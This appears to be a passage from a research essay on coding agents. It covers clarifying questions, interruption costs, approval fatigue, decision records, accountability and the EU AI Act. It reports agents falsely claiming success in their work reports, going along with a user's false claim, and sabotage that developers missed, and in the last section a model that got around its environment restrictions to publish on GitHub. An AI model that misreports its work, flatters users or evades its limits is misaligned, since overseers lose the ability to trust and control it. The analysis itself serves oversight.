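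But interruptions are a poor measure of how much people correct agents. In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, ten times as often as they interrupted. Most of the steering therefore came after the agent had stopped and shown its work. An agent that asks twice as often as people interrupt may still ask far less often than people correct it.

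Developers push back for many reasons, and a question from the agent would prevent only some of these objections. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of pushback in 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. After a second pass to remove unsupported claims, 16,118 episodes remained, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

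The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes. In 44.10% of those, the developer had left something important out of the request. In one case, the developer wanted page-by-page navigation, but the agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. Misreadings that involved such a gap made up about 12% of all episodes, or roughly one for every eleven sessions. A well-aimed clarifying question could have prevented many of them.

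Checkpoints would have helped less with the most common problem, agents breaking a rule the developer had already stated, which accounted for 38.33% of episodes. For example, some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

The 12% figure is rough because GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts on the cause of an episode only 72% of the time. The study also counts only mistakes that developers objected to in the conversation, so it excludes any that nobody had noticed by the end of the session. Checkpoints matter most for these unnoticed mistakes, and their number is unknown.

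According to Tang and colleagues, 90.5% of the visible mistakes wasted effort or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its public interface appeared to be irreversible. If that estimate holds for coding agents, always asking before an irreversible action would stop an agent about eight times per thousand tool calls. That seems tolerable, although the 0.8% figure also relies on Claude's classification.

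A newer report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and recorded whether the user or Claude made each one. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude made the other 30% or so of planning decisions, which by this definition include choosing what "inactive" means.

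Many users would have been happy to leave those choices to the agent, so the 30% is not the share of plans they objected to. The 30% could also be an underestimate, because a model reading the transcript may miss a decision when the agent just uses the login date and moves on. The report shows that Claude did more unattended work per prompt in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, about 16 actions compared with an average of about 10. More work could therefore build on a wrong choice before the user saw it.

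### What an interruption does to a person

In the worked example, each question took 5 minutes of the owner's time, including the time needed to get back to other work. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured parts of this time, but for office tasks rather than programming.

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the moment of an interruption matters. They had 25 people watch screen recordings of three tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the points between steps that most viewers agreed on, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. In each trial, they were either left undisturbed or interrupted once, at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment or a random one.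 The interruption filled the screen with the start of a news story, and the students had to pick a headline for it before continuing.

Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moment than at the best, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher. (The paper's introduction describes the 56% as a reduction from the worst moment, which would be a larger effect.) Participants also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moment. The timing of the interruption did not significantly affect how long the task took or how quickly people returned to it, though the log recorded only whole seconds. In the video task, the pop-up at the worst moment covered the clip while it was playing, so some of the annoyance may have come from missing part of it.

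*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that interruptions could make people work faster. The 48 participants, mostly German students, played a human resources manager answering a full inbox. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. The questions concerned either personnel matters, as the emails did, or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

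| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale to 20) | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration (scale to 20) | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Effort (scale to 20) | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

The minutes exclude the interruptions themselves, so interrupted people didn't necessarily finish sooner overall. They also wrote somewhat shorter emails. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this makes them more stressed. A question about the same subject was no less disruptive than one about something else. An owner may therefore find a question about the accounts just as tiring while working on that project as while doing other work.

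Interruptions had the opposite effect on speed in Conard and Marsh's *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, in which 110 undergraduates did a jigsaw puzzle. Those who worked undisturbed were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. The results may differ because email comes in short pieces with a natural break after each message, whereas someone doing a puzzle has to remember where things were.

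Programming seems closer to the puzzle, but none of these experiments tested programmers or anyone supervising an agent. They don't confirm the 5-minute figure, which could be too high for an owner sorting email and too low for one in the middle of a difficult repair. They do suggest that interruptions cause stress as well as lost time, and the decision formula doesn't account for stress.

### One person and several agents

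The person answering an agent's question may well be busy with another agent. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Three at a time was most common. Participants estimated that they did 45.3% of their coding with several sessions running and 48.6% with a single session. They usually started another session because they had to wait for the first.

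Filling the gaps while an agent runs has drawbacks. One participant, who ran five or six sessions at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. Others missed when an agent stalled or needed input, forgot which session was doing what, and struggled to resume after an interruption. A missed question can hold up a run for a long time, since four of the five harnesses tested in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) waited for approval with no time limit.

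Even a modest rate of questions adds up when several agents run at once. If four agents each ask one question an hour, their user gets 32 in an eight-hour day, and answering them at 5 minutes each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. A question worth asking when one agent is running may not be worth asking when the user has 31 others to answer that day.

Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting, summarises each session and helps the developer plan tasks that don't conflict. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. They also reported spending less effort on tracking sessions and switching between them.

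The dashboard didn't significantly improve participants' sense of control or their reported success in redirecting an agent. It helped them find the session that needed an answer, but they still had to understand the work well enough to give one. This supports keeping the reason for a question in the checkpoint record. The study didn't measure whether people answered agents' questions more accurately with the dashboard.

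### Why people stop reading permission prompts

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many permission prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites this fatigue as a reason for replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

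A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful person would approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless. To measure attention, researchers have to insert a command that a careful person would refuse and see whether users approve it.

Anthropic commissioned a test of permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the text displayed in one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

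Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, but testers approved about 83% of the commands even before they had seen many prompts, so reducing the number of prompts would not by itself make people careful. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the owner of a live database might do better. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted to make the default, though the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance.

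People also miss dangerous commands because approval prompts give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports having both problems. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine but could contain any command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

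Interviews also suggest that some approvals are habitual. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, which matters for any harness that uses past approvals to decide what to allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, similarly identifies a risk that people will ignore warnings or grant too many permissions.

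Many people avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, so the February figures on manual approval describe a practice that is already going out of use.

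Auto mode would do little to catch a wrong definition of "inactive", because it lets the agent edit files inside the project without review. It might stop a later command that deletes accounts from the live database. In one incident that influenced its design, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Auto mode's check is meant to block such a deletion because the request is vague and the action can't be undone.

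### Whether clarification questions wear out too

People may read clarification questions more carefully than permission requests. Plans are similar to clarification questions because both concern what the person wants, and Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

People may reject plans more often simply because plans contain more to disagree with, which weakens the comparison. It shows that users still object to plans, but not how many bad ones they approve. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejection rate falls as a person sees more plans.

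A clarification question also has no obvious "yes", so the owner has to read at least the options to choose between logins and purchases. This protection disappears if the harness puts a recommended answer first and lets the owner accept it by pressing Enter. After forty good recommendations, the owner may give the next one no more attention than a routine command, even when it has the wrong meaning of "inactive".

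None of these studies tests whether people check an agent's clarification questions less carefully as they answer more of them, as happens with permission prompts. A version of the experiment with 1,053 testers could. Each participant would receive a written brief and answer an agent's questions about it. The agent would recommend an option that contradicts the brief, at the fifth question for some participants and at the fiftieth for others. If more people accepted the bad recommendation at the fiftieth question, that would indicate the same decline in care. Running the experiment with and without a recommendation would show how much the recommendation contributes to the decline.

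In the break-even formula, decay would count as a higher chance of a wrong answer. If tiredness raised the owner's error rate from 10% to 30%, the threshold for asking would rise from 20% to 40%, and asking about "inactive" would no longer be worthwhile.

A needless question could then lead to rework later, on top of the time it takes. Suppose each one makes the owner half a percentage point more likely to get each of the next 20 questions wrong. If each mistake takes 50 minutes to rework, a needless question adds 5 minutes of rework on average, which doubles the time it wastes. The half point is invented, but any effect of this kind is a reason for an agent to ask less often than it would under the simple formula.

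### Asking several questions at once

In the earlier example, each question takes the owner 5 minutes, 4 of them spent breaking off and refocusing. At that rate, four separate questions take 20 minutes, while four questions in one message take 8. The actual saving from batching depends on whether each new interruption takes as much time as the first.

There is little evidence on whether combining interruptions saves time, and it is mixed. In Conard and Marsh's jigsaw experiment, people interrupted several times weren't significantly slower than people interrupted once. If that held for an owner's work, most of the lost time would come from the first interruption, and combining the later ones would save less than calculated. But one puzzle experiment that found no significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

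Plan review, in which one decision about a plan can replace many decisions about steps, is the most widely used form of batching. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. In the experiment with simulated Upwork clients, a long interview at the start produced better software than questions spread through the coding, but the experiment did not measure the burden on the client.

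Batching also has drawbacks. The first question has to wait for the others, and the agent may build on a guess in the meantime. One answer can also make the next question pointless, as when the owner says the accounts belong to a service that is about to close. A reasonable rule is to send a question immediately if it blocks the work, along with any smaller questions already waiting.

The harness can also hold a question until the owner is free. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) cites earlier research showing that deferring interruptions to a better point in someone's task reduces the harm. A coding harness can't usually detect where the owner is in a task, but it could use a calendar to wait for the end of a meeting, or deliver questions when the owner next opens the project. Nobody seems to have tested batching or deferral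 with people supervising coding agents.

### Working while the question is open

An agent waiting to hear what "inactive" means can do other work in the meantime. It can write the command that restores an archived account, set up the nightly schedule without switching it on, and lay out the admin page. It can also write the rest of the program to call a function named `is_inactive`, then fill in that function once the owner replies.

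The agent has to judge correctly which work is independent. The restore command is useful only if the owner wants to archive accounts, so it depends on the second question, though not on the first. The wasted actions that Gulati and colleagues counted don't show how well an agent can judge this, because their agents didn't know an answer was coming and didn't try to avoid dependent work.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents could separate tasks that depend on an unanswered question from tasks that don't. Long and colleagues cite a study in which tools that were better at finding dependencies between tasks ran parallel coding work about twice as fast, with a 14% improvement in pass rate. However, those tools divided up work whose requirements were known, which is a related but different problem. There appears to be no experiment that compares stopping completely with continuing only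 on independent work.

Auto mode's rule for blocked actions resembles this remedy but would be wrong for a clarification question. When the automatic check blocks an action, Anthropic has Claude look for a safer way to proceed, and Claude Code involves a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That makes sense for a forbidden command, since another command may achieve the same result safely. But an agent that treats an unanswered question the same way will guess the answer and continue. The harness should therefore mark work that depends on the answer as closed until the answer arrives.

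Developers who start another session while they wait stay productive, but they then have to answer questions from more than one agent. So an agent that can keep working while it waits for an answer may be easier to manage than adding a second agent.

### Proceeding on a stated assumption

The third remedy is for the agent to state its assumption and keep working, which lets the owner object without being interrupted. For example, it might write, "I'm treating an account as inactive if it has no login for a year." This suits choices that are easy to reverse.

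It works only if the agent reports the assumption accurately, and real sessions give some reason to doubt that it will. Tang and colleagues found that agents had misreported their own work, including by falsely claiming success, in 22.58% of the episodes to which developers objected. A person also can't correct an assumption that the report omits, and Fang and colleagues' plugin found many decisions missing from the agent's final report.

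The owner also has to read the statement. Long and colleagues cite research showing that developers often skim or ignore long records of an agent's actions. They also cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice an agent's sabotage, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor warned them. Sabotage is harder to spot than a plainly stated assumption, but the monitor's warnings were explicit, and some participants said they hadn't dwelt on them.

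Developers can't rely on the agent to find the mistake later. In Tang and colleagues' study, only 9.33% of the episodes had a resolution visible in the log, and in 91.49% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

No study has directly compared stating assumptions with asking questions in real projects. The closest encouraging evidence is the rate at which people reject plans, because a plan shows a person the agent's assumptions and the agent waits for a decision. When the agent only notes an assumption in a progress log, it continues without waiting, so an owner who says nothing may have agreed or may not have looked. The agent can make the assumption harder to miss by putting it at the top of its report, with its practical effect and a way to undo it: "Customers who never log in will count as inactive, even if their orders renew. Nothing has been archived yet." If the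 owner doesn't reply, the nightly job should stay switched off.

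## Accountability: what the record of questions shows and omits

If the owner never replies to an assumption the agent stated, nobody can later prove that the owner agreed to it. An answered question is better evidence of agreement, if the harness keeps the answer and links it to the code that followed.

### What a stored answer adds to a commit history

Git records which lines changed, when, and under whose name. SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) also attributes the code in each session to the person or the agent. In most of its sessions, the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it. In a run like the owner's, every line would carry the label "agent", whether the owner chose the definition of "inactive" or the agent guessed it.

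The checkpoint record adds who answered, which options they saw, what the agent told them and which work depended on the answer. Someone who starts from a faulty line of code needs a way to find that record, so the harness can add a few lines to the commit message:

```
Archive accounts with no purchase for a year

Decision:    inactive-accounts-1
Answered-by: shop owner (no purchase; archive)
Agent:       model, harness and configuration versions
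Approved-by: programmer who reviewed the change
```

The last two lines follow advice from Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents in *(No) Separation of Concerns* and drew lessons for software teams. They want an incident report to name a person and a configuration, because "the agent decided" identifies nobody who can be held to account. They also warn that approving a change is not the same as controlling it. A programmer who approves 600 lines may never have thought about what "inactive" means, so the example lists the person who answered separately from the person who approved. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their advice with software teams.

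Links in commit messages can break when a programmer moves a function to another file, because Git may credit the function's lines to that later commit, which has no decision attached. Tests can preserve the link for longer. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, an experimental code-editor add-on that asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes a set of tests for each answer. If someone later changes the code by accident so that it no longer follows a decision, a test listed under that decision should fail.

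Fourteen people each added one feature to a conference-management program with Aporia and another with Claude Code. Afterwards they described the rules they had built, without looking at the code. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described for the Aporia feature contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% for the Claude Code feature. Those averages imply a 61% reduction, while Kasibatla and colleagues' statistical model estimates 79%, and with 14 people both figures are rough. The participants also made about three times as many explicit decisions with Aporia. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from being asked questions and how much from keeping a record, and it tested people's memory within minutes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a record helps a stranger trace a fault months later.

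### Tracing one fault

Suppose a customer complains in March that their account has vanished, even though their order renews every month. A programmer who wasn't involved in the original run finds that `is_inactive` uses the login date, and uses Git to find where that line came from.

Without a decision record, the programmer can trace the login rule only to a commit called "Remove inactive accounts", which the agent wrote, with two passing tests that make the rule look deliberate. The owner may have asked for the rule, the agent may have guessed, or the agent may have misunderstood a different request. The programmer can ask the owner, who may not remember, or search the transcript for a choice that the agent may never have stated.

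With the record, the programmer can follow the tag in the commit message and see which of these happened:

| Entry for "inactive" | What went wrong | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner chose "no purchase" | The agent wrote the wrong rule | Correct the function and the tests |
| The owner chose "no login", and the option mentioned renewing orders | The owner knew the effect and accepted it | Ask whether the policy should change |
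| The owner chose "no login", and the option didn't mention renewing orders | The owner lacked a fact that mattered | Ask again with the fact included |
| The harness applied "no login" at the deadline | Nobody chose | Ask the owner, and review the rule for silence |
| No entry | The agent probably guessed | Ask for the first time, and check the commit for other guesses |

The faulty line of code is the same in all five cases. The programmer can repair it without another decision only when the owner had chosen "no purchase". The programmer can also use the entry on what depends on the answer to find the count on the admin page, which uses the same function. The log of outside effects lists the accounts to restore.

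The record works as evidence only if the agent can't rewrite it. An agent with permission to edit the project could change a decision file stored there, perhaps during routine cleanup. The harness should write the record itself and keep it somewhere the agent can read but not edit.

### Decisions that leave no entry

When the record shows no question about a choice, it is hard to tell why. The instruction or a settings file may have settled the choice, or the agent may never have noticed it. Cheong and colleagues point out that many such choices look like implementation details, for example how long a new feature keeps user data. The rule that deletes orders along with accounts is another such choice. The researchers advise teams to name the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a person, and to have each proposed change list every choice that the task left open.

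An assumption log puts that list together during the run. Each time the agent settles an open detail without asking, it writes down what it assumed, what the alternatives were and where it found support:

| Assumption | Alternative | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The period is one year | Another period | Project settings file |
| "Inactive" means no login | No purchase | None; the accounts table has a login date |
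| Deleting an account also deletes its orders | Keep the orders | None; the database rejected the deletion |

A reviewer can go straight to the unsupported entries. But an agent that never considers purchases can't list them as an alternative, so its log would contain only the period and perhaps the deletion of orders.

No published study appears to test whether agents keep such logs faithfully. The nearest planned test is in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a study protocol. The researchers will instruct agents to list every new external library they use, then measure what share of the libraries appears in the list. They expect the lists to be incomplete. A program can check the lists by finding the libraries in the code. Assumptions leave no such standard trace, so a study of assumption logs would need people to plant the gaps or find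 them by hand.

Studies of agents' final reports offer indirect evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the last message of each SWE-chat session with the log of what the agent had done. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. That figure exaggerates the omissions, because the method matches each statement to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as one. It also includes omissions few readers would mind, such as files the agent only opened. They also found that the further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan, which matters more for assumption logs. An agent that planned to archive accounts but switched to deleting them might still report archiving. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it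 can't confirm errors that specific.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a reader can learn from an agent's reports, using 4,799 questions about 37 repair tasks on topics such as failed attempts, remaining risks and decisions. A model that read only the reports answered 52.0% correctly, and one that read the full record of the run answered 92.7%. In one run, the agent found that changing a password could cause a server error for some sites, but a reader couldn't learn from its reports what would trigger the error. Most of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned in too little detail. For example, an owner who read "Selected inactive accounts by login date" wouldn't learn that renewing customers will lose their accounts.

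In that experiment, models both wrote the questions and acted as the readers. A second set of questions, built and graded with a different model, gave nearly the same gap, 39.8 points compared with 40.7. People might do better or worse, but they would be working from the same reports.

Xu and colleagues copied a run at a given point and put the questions to the agent itself, which answered 93.6% correctly. This is a reason to keep the saved state after the run ends, so that someone investigating a fault can restore it and ask what the agent knew. The restored state is less useful for asking why the agent did something. The questions covered facts in the recorded run, which don't include possibilities the agent never considered. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. If someone asks the restored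 agent in March why it used the login date, it may give a sensible reason that played no part in the original decision.

### False statements in reports and questions

What agents do report is also sometimes wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the run records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Their published scores imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers objected to. They found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of those problems, even as the overall rate of problems fell.

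Outright pretence seems much less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Most never passed off the shortcut as a finished job. Yang and colleagues' cases fit this pattern, because the agent had often made real edits and passed real tests, then claimed more than those edits and tests established. One agent reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check it relied on described the previous version.

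A false statement does more damage in a question than in a final report, because a person bases a decision on it. Suppose the agent wrongly tells the owner that archiving is impossible because of how the database stores orders. The owner chooses deletion, and the record shows a clear choice by the right person. Yang and colleagues collected 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted to when challenged, and 12.4% of them were faulty technical explanations, including guesses about causes that the agents presented as fact.

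A harness can limit this by filling in what it knows from its own logs, such as the current commit, the changed files and the outside effects, and labelling everything else as the agent's account. It can also run a checker like the one Yang and colleagues built, which compares each claim in a report with the record of the run. That checker caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But it checks only what an agent has written, so it can't flag an assumption that the report leaves out. The independent review in Fang and colleagues' plugin is better suited to finding those omissions.

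The agent chooses which options and facts to include in a question, so it can steer the owner's answer even when everything in the question is true. The harness should therefore store the question exactly as the owner saw it, including the order of the options and any recommendation. An entry reduced to "owner chose no login" omits the agent's part in the decision.

The agent may also fail to correct the owner. In the same set of small coding jobs, a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the false claim in all six of their replies without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did this. If the owner answers that every customer has to log in to renew an order, but the documentation describes automatic renewal, the agent should point out the conflict before it accepts the answer. Otherwise the record will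 show the owner's mistake but not that the agent could have corrected it.

### The moral crumple zone

These weaknesses matter most when someone uses the record to assign blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human responsible for an accident even though that person had only limited control over the automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft that software flies most of the way.

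One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly an aircraft whose condition they didn't understand. A checkpoint also hands a person a decision at a difficult moment, with whatever information the automated system supplies. The owner reads "Archive or delete?" on a phone between meetings, sees no mention of order history, and picks "delete" because it sounds tidier. When the accountant finds the orders missing, the record contains only the owner's name, the time and the word "delete".

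Even well-worded questions can leave a misleading record of who was responsible. An agent may make two hundred choices in a run without asking anyone and refer two others to the owner. The record of questions shows only those two, so anyone who reads it to find out who was responsible will conclude that the owner was. A vendor could also use questions to protect itself, by having its agent ask for consent to anything risky, whether or not the person can judge the risk.

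Without a checkpoint, customers would probably still blame the owner, who gave the instruction and accepted the finished program. Being asked gives the owner a chance to prevent the harm. A complete record can also clear the owner by showing what they were not told. If the stored question doesn't mention orders, the owner can point to that omission. After an unrecorded chat, it would be their word against the agent's summary.

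This reply is convincing for questions about what the owner wants. The owner is best placed to say whether a customer who only browses still counts as active, and it's fair to hold them to the answer. The reply is much weaker for technical consequences, such as whether deleting an account will also erase its orders, because the agent had read the database rules and the owner hadn't. The question should therefore state the consequences the agent knows about and offer "I can't tell from this" or "ask the accountant" as an answer. If the agent leaves out a consequence it found, the owner is responsible for choosing to delete the accounts, but hardly for losing the orders.

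The reply also depends on people reading the whole entry, not just the name. Cheong and colleagues propose testing whether phrases such as "the agent decided" shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that make and deploy agents. Researchers could similarly show people the same accident with no record, with only the owner's choice, or with the full question, and ask who was at fault.

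### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their operation can be traced to a degree that suits their purpose. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against over-relying on it, override its output and stop it.

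A system is high-risk mainly if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, or is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Writing software is not a listed purpose, so an agent that cleans up a shop's accounts would normally fall outside both articles. The same agent could come under them if a company used it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating its programmers' performance.

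The software that an agent writes can be high-risk even if the agent isn't. If a company uses a coding agent to build a program that ranks job applicants, the duties for high-risk systems apply to the ranking program. Its technical documentation must set out the key design choices, including any the agent made, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. The agent's answered questions and a log of its assumptions would supply part of that.

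None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't plainly require a record of who chose what. Its general rule concerns events, and it specifies that the log must identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for compliance, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation and poor oversight. This is the paper's own interpretation of the law. A checkpoint record would supply some of the missing information, since it shows when the agent handed a decision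 to a person and what that person did with it.

Other laws apply whichever tool wrote the code. If the shop holds data about people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to be able to show that it handles the data lawfully. The shop can't defend a decision to archive or delete accounts by saying that the agent made it, but a record of the decision and the reasons for it is useful evidence.

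### Voluntary pauses and enforced limits

Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, which is a different kind of control from a checkpoint. A checkpoint depends on the agent choosing to ask, while a limit is enforced by something outside the model that blocks the action regardless of the model's output.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, got around the restrictions on its environment and published them on GitHub. A question tool does not prevent such actions if the agent doesn't stop to use it.

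Written instructions have the same weakness. Cheong and colleagues note that a rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, records what a team intends but doesn't enforce it. For the accounts job, the instruction would be "ask before deleting customer data". To enforce it, the team would give the agent a database login that can't delete anything, and set the harness to keep the nightly job off until a person approves it. Since an agent can also edit the tests that check its work, Cheong and colleagues suggest making a named person responsible for those files.

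Enforced limits can also fail, as the GitHub case shows. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that follows the whole run and looks for attempts to get around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user even if the agent doesn't ask a question. The monitor's log should be kept with the record of questions, because an agent that ignores its limits may not have asked any.
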